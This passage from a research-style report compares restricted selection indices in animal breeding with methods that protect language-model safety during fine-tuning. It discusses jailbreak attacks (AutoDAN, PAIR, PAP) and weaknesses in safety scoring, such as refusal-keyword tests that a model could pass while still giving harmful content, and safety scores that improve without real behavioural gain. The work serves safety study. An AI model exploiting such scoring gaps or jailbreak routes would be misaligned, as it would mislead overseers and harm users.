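If gene B is the only gene that affects the restricted trait, with effects $\beta_U$ on U and $\beta_R$ on R, the ratio in the index is

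$$\frac{G_{UR}}{G_{RR}} = \frac{2p(1-p)\,\beta_U\beta_R}{2p(1-p)\,\beta_R^2} = \frac{\beta_U}{\beta_R}$$

The frequency cancels, so the ratio stays correct as the frequency changes. Gene B's effect on the index is $\beta_U - (\beta_U/\beta_R)\beta_R = 0$, so selection does not act on it. All the improvement comes from gene D, which affects only the trait being improved. That improvement stops when every animal carries the better variant of gene D.

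The ratio usually changes when a second gene affects R. Suppose each copy of a variant of gene B adds 1 to both U and R, and each copy of a variant of another gene adds 1 to R only. If the variants start at frequencies of 20% and 50% respectively, the covariance of U and R is 0.32 and the variance of R is 0.82, so the ratio is 0.39. Selection on U − 0.39R makes gene B's variant more common and the other variant less common. In the first generation, the effects of these two changes on R cancel.

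As gene B's variant becomes more common, gene B contributes more to the variance and the other gene contributes less. The change at gene B then outweighs the opposing change at the other gene, so R rises. In Mortimer and James's model, ten generations of selecting the best 20% raised U by 1.6 units and R by 0.6. When both variants started at 50%, the two genes' effects on R continued to cancel out, so R did not change, while U rose by 1.0.

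A restriction in the model generally lasts only when a single gene affects R. When more than one gene does, the restriction lasts only if the covariance and the variance of R change in proportion, which usually requires a coincidence such as equal starting frequencies.

Some of their published figures seem to be wrong. One version of the model contains only genes B and C, with effects of equal size and variants that are equally common. The genetic covariance is zero, so the index for improving Y while restricting X ranks the animals on Y. Selection should then make gene B's variant more common and gene C's rarer at the same speed, leaving X unchanged. In the table, however, X and Y both rise by 2.0 units, as they would if gene C affected both traits in the same direction. This apparent error does not affect the cases without an active gene C, which are enough to show that selection can break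 a restriction that was exact at the start.

The model probably exaggerates how quickly this happens in real populations. A trait such as body weight depends on many genes with small effects, and selection changes the frequency of each one slowly. Mortimer and James expected the same kind of breakdown, but more slowly.

Covariances may also change sooner than variances. Mortimer and James cite 1966 theoretical work by Bohren, Hill and Robertson that reached this conclusion. A covariance can be the small difference between large positive and negative contributions. If genes like B contribute 0.5 and genes like C contribute −0.4, the covariance is 0.1. A 20% fall in the contribution from genes like B would reduce the covariance to zero, but the variance of R would fall by at most 11% if all the effects are of equal size.

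### Which causes can the experiments tell apart?

Each cause should leave a different pattern across generations and lines, assuming that every line comes from the same population and uses the same index:

| Cause | When the restricted trait starts to drift | Upward and downward lines | Replicate lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error in the estimates | In the first generation | Equal changes in opposite directions | Similar |
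| Change in the frequencies of gene variants | Gradually, as selection continues | Often unequal changes | Similar |
| Random genetic drift | At any time | Unrelated changes | Different |

Linkage disequilibrium is harder to recognise. Selection can create it within a few generations, and it can change the covariances in every replicate. Stopping selection would help identify it, because random mating halves the association between genes on different chromosomes each generation without changing the expected frequencies of their variants. Associations between genes close together on a chromosome last much longer.

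An underestimated correlation best explains the mouse weights, but the experiment can't show whether the correlation was always 0.91 or rose during selection. McCarthy and Doolittle's estimates increased from 0.78 in the first five generations to 0.95 in the next five and 0.97 in the last five. This apparent increase is unreliable because sampling error was large enough to put two of the separate estimates for upward and downward selection above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation.

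For the low-fat mice, the unequal results in the two directions make a simple error in the estimates a less likely explanation, and Eisen's second phase rules out weak selection. Changes in gene variants, linkage disequilibrium and random genetic drift remain possible explanations. The 1977 experiment on feed intake is the best evidence that covariances changed during selection, but it had no replicates.

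The successes are no easier to interpret. The high-fat lines are the most convincing case because the restriction worked in both phases of a replicated experiment. The turkeys' adult weight may have stayed constant because the ratio in the index was right, or because two errors cancelled out.

To separate the causes, an experiment would need several replicate lines in each direction, new estimates of the covariances during selection, and a few generations without selection at the end. None of these experiments combined all three.

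## When does protected fine-tuning still lose safety?

Restricted indices failed in some breeding experiments because the breeder used the wrong covariances, and in others probably because the covariances changed. Protected fine-tuning can fail in similar ways, because the method may protect directions that do not affect the safety behaviour, or the directions that do may change during training. A developer can also hold a safety score steady while the behaviour it is meant to measure gets worse, which is harder to notice.

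### Do the protected directions carry safety?

Several methods subtract a model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards, and treat the largest directions in the difference as the safety subspace. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights.

They took the difference between each aligned model and its base version, and ordered its directions by size with singular value decomposition. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems, on 4,000 harmful answers, or on a mixture with 20% harmful data. If $\Delta$ is the finished update to a weight matrix $W$ and $P$ is the projector onto the top directions, they could build two new models:

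$$W + P\Delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad W + (\mathbf{I}-P)\Delta$$

The first keeps only the part of the update in the supposed safety subspace, and the second removes that part. If the subspace carried safety, removing it from the mixed update should eliminate most of the harm without affecting performance in mathematics.

Shrinking an update in any way weakens its effects, so the experiment needs controls. Ponkshe and colleagues repeated each projection with the same number of directions picked at random from the weight difference, and again with directions from a random matrix.

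Removing the top directions from the mixed update lowered harmfulness and mathematics accuracy together. Harmfulness fell at about the same rate as it did with random directions removed, so the targeted restriction protected safety no better than a random one, and it lowered accuracy faster.

The results differ slightly for the models that kept only the top directions. The table shows how much of each update's effect remained when they kept half of the directions. This is calculated from GSM8K accuracy for the mathematics update, and from GPT-4o-mini's harm ratings of answers to AdvBench prompts for the harmful update. The random columns average the two controls.

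| Model | Mathematics gain kept, top directions | Mathematics gain kept, random | Harm kept, top directions | Harm kept, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52% | 41% | 56% | 44% |
| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 7% | 44% | 25% |

The top directions carry more of both effects than random directions do. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are simply the directions in which any update changes the model most. But in Llama-2-7B and the two smaller Qwen models, the advantage of the top directions is clearly larger for harm than for mathematics. The top directions may therefore be somewhat selective for harm, although the mathematics figures are rough because accuracies are rounded to whole percentages.

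They also compared the main directions of the different updates. Harmful training and alignment training have opposite effects on refusals, so their updates should overlap the most if safety had its own subspace. That pair did not have the largest overlap in any layer of any model. In the aligned models, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. Part of that overlap could arise because both runs started from the same weights and used the same settings.

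The result held when they projected one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-1.5B and when they trained a Llama model for safety with DPO. In the two smaller Qwen models, general knowledge scores stayed steady and refusals of harmless prompts stayed at 3% to 6%, so neither general damage nor excessive refusing explains the harm scores.

How much this result matters depends on where a method gets its directions. It raises doubts about Safe LoRA, which projects updates onto directions taken from such a weight difference. Safe LoRA did lower attack success rates in some of the tests described earlier, perhaps partly because its projection also makes the update smaller. SafeGrad and SPF take their directions from safety gradients, which Ponkshe and colleagues did not test.

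The activations for two sets of harmful prompts did not always share more directions with each other than with those for mathematics problems. For null-space methods, this suggests that the restriction will interfere with the fine-tuning task. The guarantee that outputs on the sampled prompts stay fixed still holds, because it doesn't depend on what else uses the same directions.

The experiment may overestimate the loss of accuracy. Ponkshe and colleagues removed directions from a finished update, so the model could not learn the mathematics in another way. A method that restricts every training step lets the remaining weights adapt. They also tested only linear subspaces, and a curved set of weights could separate safety from the task even if no linear subspace does.

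### A contrary result from LSSF

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *LSSF* that safety occupies a low-rank subspace that stays stable during fine-tuning and is isolated from general abilities. To repair a model after fine-tuning, they train a copy of the safe model on 500 harmful questions and answers, then reverse the weight change to get a "safety vector" that should make a model safer. Next they run 128 harmful prompts with refusals through the original model and find the main directions in each layer's outputs. They project the safety vector onto these directions and add the result to the fine-tuned model.

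After training on a question-classification task, Llama-3.1-8B refused 4% of AdvBench's harmful requests. After the repair, it refused all of them, and its accuracy on the task was 64%, compared with 63% before. RESTA, which adds a safety vector without this projection, raised refusals to only 33% and cut accuracy to 25%.

The best evidence for separation comes from another test, in which Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist jailbreaks. The table compares the original model, the trained model, and the original model plus only the projected part of the weight change.

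| Llama-3.1-8B | Jailbreak prompts refused | Instruction-following (IFEval) | Hard reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81% | 81.7 | 68.3 |
| After jailbreak training | 92% | 35.0 | 20.0 |
| Original + projected part | 92% | 81.9 | 68.5 |

The projection kept the safety gain and removed the damage. However, Zhou and colleagues did not test a random subspace with the same number of dimensions as a control, as Ponkshe and colleagues did. A smaller weight change does less damage whatever its direction, and perhaps even a small one is enough to raise refusals from 81% to 92%. Zhou and colleagues' proof doesn't settle the question either, because it assumes that the part of the safety vector that suppresses general abilities does not contribute to the layer's main outputs on harmful prompts, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

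The evidence that the subspace stays stable is also indirect. Zhou and colleagues infer this because directions calculated from the original model still work when used to repair the fine-tuned one. But a strong enough push towards refusal might work even if the subspace had rotated. They did not recalculate the subspace after fine-tuning and measure its angle to the original.

Both results could be right, because they concern different operations. Adding a component can restore refusals even if the model has many ways to lose them. Removing one set of directions from a task update blocks only some of those ways. The two teams also define the subspace differently, one from a layer's outputs on harmful prompts and the other from a weight difference. Both used Qwen2.5-7B, so it would be fairly easy to compare the results directly by running the LSSF repair with random subspaces and the removal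 test with the LSSF subspace. If random subspaces repaired the model equally well, the claim of separation would fail. If removing the LSSF subspace from a mixed update reduced harm much more than accuracy, Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion would apply only to weight differences.

### Freezing neurons

Some of the worst results for a protective method come from Kim and colleagues' tests of SN-Tune, which they describe as freezing the neurons most important for safety. In all six chat models in their main comparison, the average attack success rate was 6 to 45 percentage points higher with SN-Tune than with no protection. The largest rise, from 9.3% to 54.4%, was in Llama-3.1-8B after training on mathematics.

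Freezing the wrong neurons can't easily explain this. SN-Tune selects at most 1% of the weights, so if those weights had nothing to do with safety, freezing them should have barely changed training and left the model about as unsafe as the unprotected one, not far worse.

Another of Kim and colleagues' experiments also suggests that the main cause is something other than a poor choice of frozen weights. When they added WSR-Tune to SN-Tune on Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate fell only from 27.2% to 23.1%, although WSR-Tune alone brought it to 6.9%. If the choice of weights were the main problem, adding WSR-Tune's better choice should have helped much more.

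The models may have differed before the task training began. Ponkshe and colleagues describe the same published method as one that updates only the safety neurons. If Kim and colleagues used it that way in the safety-training stage, the models trained with it would have had much weaker safety training than the others. Kim and colleagues also chose learning rates separately for each method. The 54.4% is therefore a reason for caution about the whole procedure, but only weak evidence about the effect of freezing itself.

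The paper's appendix has a cleaner comparison. On Llama-2-7B, freezing the neurons that another method identified as critical for safety lowered the attack success rate from 20.8% to 15.8%. Protecting low-rank components of the weights lowered it to 15.1%. We would expect these partial reductions if the protected weights carried some, but not all, of the safety behaviour. Even when a protected weight is necessary for refusal, changing other weights can still undo it.

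Whether a method protects safety can also depend on the choice of safety data. In Kim and colleagues' main tests, AsFT left Llama-2-7B much safer than ordinary LoRA did. When they replaced the safety data with examples based on another collection, BeaverTails, AsFT had a higher attack success rate than ordinary LoRA (19.9% versus 13.9%). AsFT preserves a direction taken from a weight difference, so different safety data can change that direction.

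A breeder who builds an index on the wrong genetic covariance has the same problem. The restricted trait starts to drift in the first generation, no matter how carefully the breeder applies the index.

### Can training curve back into the sensitive directions?

Protected directions that are correct when fine-tuning starts may not stay correct. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that the curvature of the task loss steers training into safety-sensitive directions, and that null-space projections and similar defences fail because they deal only with the starting point. Their theorem supports the claim about curvature better than the claim about defences.

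They measure safety by the probability that the model gives to a set of good responses. Close to the starting weights, the loss of safety from an update $\Delta$ is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the model's output probabilities react to movement in each direction. The sensitive subspace consists of the eigenvectors of $F$ with the largest eigenvalues, and $P$ now stands for the projector onto it.

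Their alignment instability condition has three parts, where $g$ is the task gradient at the starting weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss:

- A few directions contain nearly all the sensitivity. The eigenvalues for these directions are at least $\lambda$, and all the others add up to no more than a small number $\varepsilon$.
- The task gradient starts almost perpendicular to these directions, so $\lVert Pg\rVert \le \varepsilon$.
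- The curvature of the task loss turns the path towards them, with $\lVert F^{1/2}PHg\rVert \ge \gamma$.

Training starts out in the direction $-g$. As the weights move, the gradient changes, and the path bends:

$$\theta(t)-\theta_0 = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + \dots$$

Here $t$ is training time, the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The first term has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, but the second does, and it grows with $t^2$. The loss of safety depends on the square of this movement, so it grows roughly as $\gamma^2t^4/8$, and doubling the training time would multiply it by 16.

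This can happen in a model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, that both start at zero. The task loss is $x - xy$ and the safety loss is $\tfrac12y^2$. The task gradient is initially (1, 0), perpendicular to the sensitive direction $y$. Training lowers $x$, but once $x$ is negative, the gradient's $y$ component is no longer zero and $y$ starts to fall too. At time $t = 0.1$, $y$ is about −0.005 and the safety loss is about 0.0000125. At $t = 0.2$, $y$ is about −0.02 and the safety loss is about 0.0002, 16 times as much.

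The example follows the fourth-power law, but Springer and colleagues' proof does not establish the law in general. Their lower bound subtracts an error term that can be as large as a constant times $t^3$. For short training times, $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$, so the bound can be negative and guarantee nothing. For longer times, the approximation behind the proof may no longer hold.

### What the theorem implies for projection

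The theorem describes ordinary training with no projection, so it shows why a developer can't check that the two gradients are perpendicular at the start and then train freely. If the developer instead projects every step, the weights follow $-(\mathbf{I}-P)g$. Since $P(\mathbf{I}-P)=0$, no step has any component in the original sensitive subspace, and the total displacement there stays at zero however strongly the task loss curves. In the example, removing the $y$ part of every step keeps $y$ at exactly zero.

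This argument requires the projection to act on the finished step, after the optimiser has rescaled it. It also leaves two real dangers.

One is that the sensitive subspace itself turns as the weights change. Springer and colleagues limit this rotation with a standard result about eigenvectors. If $P_0$ and $P_t$ are the projectors at the start and at time $t$, then

$$\lVert P_t-P_0\rVert \le \frac{2L}{\Lambda}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

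where $L$ limits how quickly $F$ changes with the weights, and $\Lambda$ is the gap between the smallest eigenvalue inside the sensitive subspace and the largest one outside it. With projection, $P_0\Delta = 0$, so the movement in the new sensitive subspace is at most $2L\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/\Lambda$. Rotation is most dangerous when the gap is small, meaning that the method protects one direction and leaves out another of nearly equal importance.

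Suppose that the safety loss in the two-weight model is $\tfrac12(y+x^2)^2$. At the start the loss is sensitive only to $y$, so the developer protects $y$ by holding it at zero. Moving $x$ to −0.1 then raises the loss to 0.00005, and moving it to −0.2 raises it to 0.0008, so the loss again grows as the fourth power of $x$ despite the projection. By the time $x$ reaches −0.1, the sensitive direction has turned from (0, 1) to (−0.2, 1). If the developer took small steps and recalculated the protected direction at each one, $y + x^2$ would stay close to zero.

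Springer and colleagues note that a projection could work if it tracked the subspace as it moved. SafeGrad already recalculates its direction at every step. The OGPSA tests described earlier gave mixed results on how often such recalculation is necessary.

The other danger is error in the estimated direction. Let the safety loss be $\tfrac12y^2$ again, and suppose the developer protects a direction 10° away from $y$. Moving 0.2 along the permitted direction then changes $y$ by about 0.035 and raises the safety loss by 0.0006. This is three times the 0.0002 increase from training without projection, because the faulty projection turned a harmless gradient into a slightly harmful one. The damage from this error grows only with the square of the distance, so over a longer run the projection would still be better than no projection.

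Rotation doesn't affect the null-space guarantee for the sampled prompts. The breeding counterpart of rotation is the failure in Mortimer and James's model, where the index was exact at first but selection itself made it wrong.

### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The selected Alpaca examples in the table are harmless instructions that other researchers picked for having gradients similar to those of harmful data.

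| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Conversation summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
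| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

In Springer and colleagues' table, fine-tuning increased harmfulness in all but two cases. Llama's harmfulness score did not rise after LoRA training on summaries or on mathematics. They still conclude that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness and that some loss of safety is unavoidable.

To predict the damage, they calculated an overlap score for each model, which is the final weight change multiplied on both sides by an estimate of $F$. With full fine-tuning, this score was much higher for the bad-advice and openly harmful data than for the ordinary tasks. But it failed to predict the harm from the selected Alpaca examples, which did about as much harm as the bad advice. It also poorly predicted Qwen's result on mathematics, where the overlap was low but the harm score reached 3.42.

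With LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relationship with harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, making a Fisher matrix from the original model less informative, or that the score omits curvature, which may matter more for LoRA. Both explanations are plausible but untested. This is a serious gap because many of the protective methods train LoRA adapters.

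The evidence for a small sensitive subspace also needs careful interpretation. The estimate of $F$ came from 100 safe responses, with the gradients compressed to 4,096 dimensions. If each response supplied one gradient, the matrix could have at most 100 positive eigenvalues, so most directions would look insensitive even if they weren't.

The experiments did not measure $\gamma$, because calculating the curvature required too much computation. They also did not test whether harmfulness grew with the fourth power of training time, and they included no projection method. They show that some updates overlap with safety-sensitive directions, but not that curvature caused the overlap or that projection would have failed to prevent it.

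### When the score misses the behaviour

A method may protect the right directions throughout training and still let the model become less safe if its developers measure safety too narrowly. Kim and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much the choice of test matters. They tested AdvBench's harmful requests in plain form and under three kinds of jailbreak. AutoDAN automatically searches for natural-sounding prompts that get past refusals, PAIR uses one model to revise prompts against another, and PAP rewrites requests using persuasion techniques. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

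| Method | Plain requests | AutoDAN | PAIR | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no protection | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 33.1 |
| SN-Tune | 1.7 | 74.2 | 57.5 | 83.9 |
| WSR-Tune | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 21.3 |

The SN-Tune model answered about nine of 520 plain requests. A developer who ran only that test would probably approve the model, even though it answers most of the same requests when someone disguises them. Even the unprotected model, which refused every plain request, answered a third of the persuasive ones.

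Much of the evidence on protective methods has a weakness, which is that it doesn't test the protected models against jailbreaks. Ponkshe and colleagues measured harmfulness on plain AdvBench requests, as did Springer and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues used jailbreaks to test separation but not to test the repaired task models, for which they report refusal rates close to 100%.

Measured safety also depends on how answers are scored. Kim and colleagues counted an attack as successful unless the answer began with one of a fixed list of refusal phrases. A model that opens with "I cannot" and then gives the dangerous instructions would pass this test. This could happen with a null-space method, since its exact guarantee can end at the first token of the answer. A broken model that gives meaningless replies could also score as dangerous on this keyword test but safe in Zhou and colleagues' study.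 The keyword test counts a meaningless reply as a successful attack, whereas Zhou and colleagues treated the verdicts of a classifier, Llama Guard 3, as a refusal rate, so a meaningless reply that it labels safe would count as a refusal.

Kim and colleagues checked their keyword scoring by having another classifier, WildGuard, judge the same answers from the Llama-2 models. WSR-Tune kept its large advantage, with an attack success rate on the 7B model of 7.4% by WildGuard and 6.9% by keywords. SafeInstr's improvement over unprotected training shrank from 7.2 points by keywords to 2.4 by WildGuard. They did not repeat the check on Llama-3.1-8B, so SN-Tune's 54.4% on that model depends on the keyword list. WildGuard was also used to judge only whether the model refused, not how much an answer would help someone do harm.

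Developers want to keep other behaviours besides refusal. Springer and colleagues treat alignment as a set of skills that can fail separately, including refusal, medical accuracy and factual correctness. A projection calculated from refusals protects the other skills only where their gradients overlap with it. The OGPSA tests showed the same limit for general abilities.

Protected fine-tuning that holds a safety loss fixed on a small set of prompts could keep the model's responses to those prompts safe while its behaviour in other situations becomes less safe. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported a related problem in May 2026, though they were not studying protected fine-tuning. They found that safety training on cases similar to a particular test improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits.

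Breeders have also had this problem. The index scores of Eisen's mice did not show what had happened to the individual traits, but Eisen could find this out by measuring the traits directly. A developer has no complete list of the harmful requests people will make, so even a thorough set of tests can leave out the kind of request that the model now handles differently.

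## Do penalties, repairs and repeated measurement work better than exact restrictions?

An exact restriction sets the expected change to zero but does not reverse a change that has already happened. Penalties, repairs and repeated measurement can reverse it, as long as someone measures the right behaviour and decides how much improvement to give up for it. Breeders have used alternatives to the zero restriction since the 1960s and still disagree about which is best. Most of these alternatives have a counterpart in fine-tuning, though some counterparts are only roughly similar.

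### Asking for a set rate of change

In 1962 Tallis extended the restricted index so that a breeder could ask for changes other than zero. If $d$ lists the desired changes, the condition $C^{\top}Gb = 0$ becomes $C^{\top}Gb = d$. Mallard showed in 1972 that this does not give the best index. The actual change is $i\,Gb/\sigma_I$, so the coefficients can fix only the proportions between the traits' changes, while their size also depends on how hard the breeder selects. Harville (1975) and later Tallis (1985) therefore left the size free and required $C^{\top}Gb = \theta d$, with the number $\theta$ chosen so that the index predicts merit as well as possible.

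Itoh and Yamada (1987), in *Comparisons of selection indices achieving predetermined proportional gains*, write the solution as

$$b = b_{\text{restricted}} + \theta\,P^{-1}GC\,(C^{\top}GP^{-1}GC)^{-1}d$$

The first term is the restricted index, and the added term moves the listed traits in the desired proportions. Mallard had suggested another way to get the same index. If U should rise three times as fast as R, then U − 3R should not change, so the breeder can put a zero restriction on that combination. Itoh and Yamada prove that the two methods and Harville's version are equivalent.

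When the breeder sets a desired change for every trait, the economic weights drop out and the formula reduces to the desired-gains index that Pesek and Baker described in 1969:

$$b = G^{-1}d$$

In the two-trait example with a genetic covariance of 0.6, requiring a change in U and none in R gives the restricted index, U − 0.6R. Requiring three units of change in U for every unit in R gives U − 0.33R. Per unit of selection intensity, this second index raises U by 0.59 and R by 0.20, compared with 0.45 and 0 under the restriction. Allowing R to rise a third as fast as U therefore regains about half of the improvement in U lost to the restriction.

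The proportional index can also move traits in the opposite direction to the one the breeder wants. In one of Itoh and Yamada's poultry examples, $\theta$ was −0.05, so selection would have moved every listed trait the wrong way. This happens when the desired changes conflict with the economic weights. The breeder can detect it before selecting any birds by checking the sign of $\theta$.

The same algebra works for gradients. A developer who wants the safety loss to fall a third as fast as the task loss can remove the task gradient's component along $g_{\text{safe}} - \tfrac13 g_{\text{task}}$. In the two-weight model with gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 1), this leaves (0.36, 0.48). A step of size 0.1 then lowers the task loss by 0.036 and the safety loss by 0.012. This might suit a developer who thinks the original model refuses too little. But none of the protective methods described so far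 lets developers set such a ratio.

Breeders can also aim for a specific trait level. Werner's (2023) manual for plant breeders, *Using a desired gains index for multi-trait selection with BLUPs*, gives the example of 500 bean lines that on average flower after 34.5 days and take 40 minutes to cook. The breeder wants a higher-yielding bean that flowers at 35 days and cooks in 37 minutes, so the desired gains are the differences between these targets and the current averages. If the breeder recalculates the differences every generation and flowering drifts to 35.4 days, the next goal will be to bring it back by 0.4 days, whereas with a zero restriction the goal would be to keep it at 35.4.

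A desired-gains index still needs a good estimate of $G$. Eisen's 1993 mouse experiment included a desired-gains index designed to raise body and carcass weight and reduce two fat deposits in set proportions. The individual traits did not closely match the predictions, as with the restricted index in the same experiment.

### Putting a price on the restricted trait

Gibson and Kennedy (1990), in *The use of constrained selection indexes in breeding for economic merit*, argue that breeders who select for profit should avoid restrictions. Every restricted index is equivalent to an ordinary index with some set of economic weights, so a breeder who imposes a restriction chooses those weights without examining them. If the true economic weights are known and linear, no restricted index can do better than the ordinary one.

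In the formula $b = P^{-1}G(a - Cv)$, the multiplier $v$ is the hidden price. It is 0.79 in the two-trait example, so the restricted index is equivalent to an ordinary index in which a unit of R costs 0.79 times what a unit of U is worth. If R really costs 0.3 times what U is worth, the ordinary index gains 0.58 in merit per unit of selection intensity and the restricted index gains 0.45, which is 22% less. The hidden price also depends on the genetic and phenotypic covariances, which are unrelated to the cost of feeding a turkey. Halving these covariances in the example lowers the hidden price from 0.79 to 0.44.

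Breeders often say that they use restrictions because they can't put a price on a trait. Gibson and Kennedy reply that breeders can always estimate one and test how much the result changes if the estimate is wrong. *Different goals, common ground* (Berry, Miglior and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of dairy indexes in 21 countries, suggests that moderate errors in prices matter little. Applying different countries' prices for milk traits to the same Irish genetic evaluations produced bull rankings with an average correlation of 0.92. The average was 0.76 with each country's own evaluations, so the genetic estimates caused more of the disagreement than the prices did.

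However, profit is often nonlinear. Yamada (1995), in *Are economic selection indices always superior to a desired gains index?*, argues that a desired-gains index may then be more efficient, and that a fair comparison has to cover several generations. Gibson and Kennedy argue that linear weights give very nearly the best response even when profit is nonlinear. The two-trait example shows how both claims could be right. Suppose R starts at its ideal value and profit is U minus half the square of R's distance from that value. At the start, a small change in R barely changes profit, so R's economic weight is zero. The table gives the profit when the breeder selects at an intensity of 1.

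| Index | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|
| Economic weights from the start kept throughout | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Economic weights recalculated after one generation | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Restricted index | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The economic index performs better than the restricted index in the first generation, but worse in the second if its weights are out of date. Recalculating the weights makes it the better index again.

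Dairy breeders have not settled on one approach. Berry and colleagues found that eight of the 21 countries set their weights from economic values alone, six from desired gains alone, and seven from both. Berry and colleagues regard both methods as valid. Economic values are easier to defend with evidence, while desired gains give more control over traits such as health and welfare, which may earn little money but matter in the long run. The beef-cattle study described earlier, *Selection index for beef cattle that maximizes overall growth*, illustrates the difference. Its unrestricted index produced the most total growth but missed the required weights at particular ages.

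### Safety penalties and mixed-in examples

In the penalised loss $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{safe}}$, the weight $\lambda$ corresponds closely to an economic weight in breeding. It is the amount of task loss the developer would accept to avoid one unit of safety loss. Gradient projection also implies a value of $\lambda$, which is 0.5 in the two-weight model, but it recalculates this value at every step, while an ordinary penalty keeps it fixed.

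SafeInstr imposes the price through the safety examples that it mixes into the task data. If a share $m$ of the examples are safety examples, the average gradient is

$$(1-m)\,g_{\text{task}} + m\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

which points the same way as a penalty with $\lambda = m/(1-m)$. Cancelling the conflict in the two-weight model would require a third of the data to be safety examples. For equally long gradients with a cosine of −0.05, about 5% would be enough.

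A fixed penalty allows some drift but pulls the model back, because the safety gradient grows as the safety loss rises. Suppose the safety loss is $\tfrac12y^2$ and the task pushes $y$ upwards with a constant gradient of 0.1. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 1$, $y$ settles at 0.1, where the two gradients cancel. An exact projection would keep $y$ at zero. But if an error during training moved $y$ to 0.2, the penalty would bring it back to 0.1, while the projection would hold it at 0.2. SafeGrad gets some of both benefits by projecting the task gradient and then adding a safety step.

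Adding safety examples during fine-tuning protects only against the kinds of request that the examples represent. A breeder would have the same problem if a selection index gave the right weight to the wrong trait. Zhou and colleagues tested VLGuard, another method that adds safety examples, on Llama-3.1-8B. After training on question classification, the model refused 87% of AdvBench's harmful requests, compared with 4% without protection. On CATQA, a different set of harmful questions, it refused only 15%, compared with 12% without protection.

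Besides alternating between task and safety training, Lisa adds a penalty on how far the weights move:

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

Here $L$ is the loss for the current phase, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference point, such as the weights at the start of that phase, and $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues say the penalty is meant to prevent the weights from drifting too far.

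This penalty limits movement in harmful and harmless directions alike. If the task loss were linear, the best update would be $-g_{\text{task}}/\mu$, a shorter step in the usual direction. In the two-weight model, every fall of 0.1 in the task loss would still raise the safety loss by 0.1. The nearest breeding counterpart is choosing parents less strictly, which slows wanted and unwanted change equally.

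Because real losses are curved, the penalty restricts movement most in directions where the task has little to gain. That could protect safety if the damage comes mainly from movement the task doesn't need. Otherwise, Lisa's protection has to come from its safety-training phases. In Zhou and colleagues' test on question classification, the Llama model trained with Lisa refused 89% of the requests in both AdvBench and CATQA, much broader protection than VLGuard gave. However, its accuracy was 45%, compared with 63% for ordinary fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5-7B, Lisa gave even better protection and lowered accuracy by only one point.

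### Limits on a few decisive tokens

A penalty can also apply to the model's output probabilities. Wang and colleagues found that a weak penalty on changes in the probabilities of all tokens failed to protect safety, while a strong one kept the model from learning the task. Their method, PACT, penalises changes only for tokens that safety training made more likely, such as "cannot".

PACT gives each listed token $v$ a weight $V(v)$, which is the average increase in its probability between the base model and the safety-trained model. During fine-tuning, the frozen original model reads the same training examples and supplies a reference at every position in the answer:

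$$p^{\text{safety}}_{\text{ref}}(v) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(v)\,V(v)}{\sum_{v'} p_{\text{ref}}(v')\,V(v')}$$

PACT then penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this reference and the current model's unweighted probabilities for the listed tokens. If two tokens are equally likely in the original model and one has twice the weight of the other, the reference gives them two thirds and one third. Even the original model would not match the reference exactly, so the penalty is not a zero restriction. PACT pushes the model towards the tokens with the largest weights, which makes it more like a desired-gains index.

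PACT's penalty may also miss an important change, a shift of probability away from all the listed tokens. The reference probabilities add up to 1 over these tokens. If PACT rescales the current model's probabilities in the same way, the penalty depends only on how the model divides probability among them. A model that moved the same proportion of each token's probability to "Sure" would then receive no penalty.

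Harmful training examples cause another difficulty, because the original model may itself give refusal tokens less probability after the start of a harmful answer, which makes it a poor reference. PACT therefore runs the original model a second time without the prompt and mixes the two references. The mixture depends on how many of the listed tokens it takes to cover 90% of the probability on the list, with one or two suggesting a confident refusal and many suggesting uncertainty.

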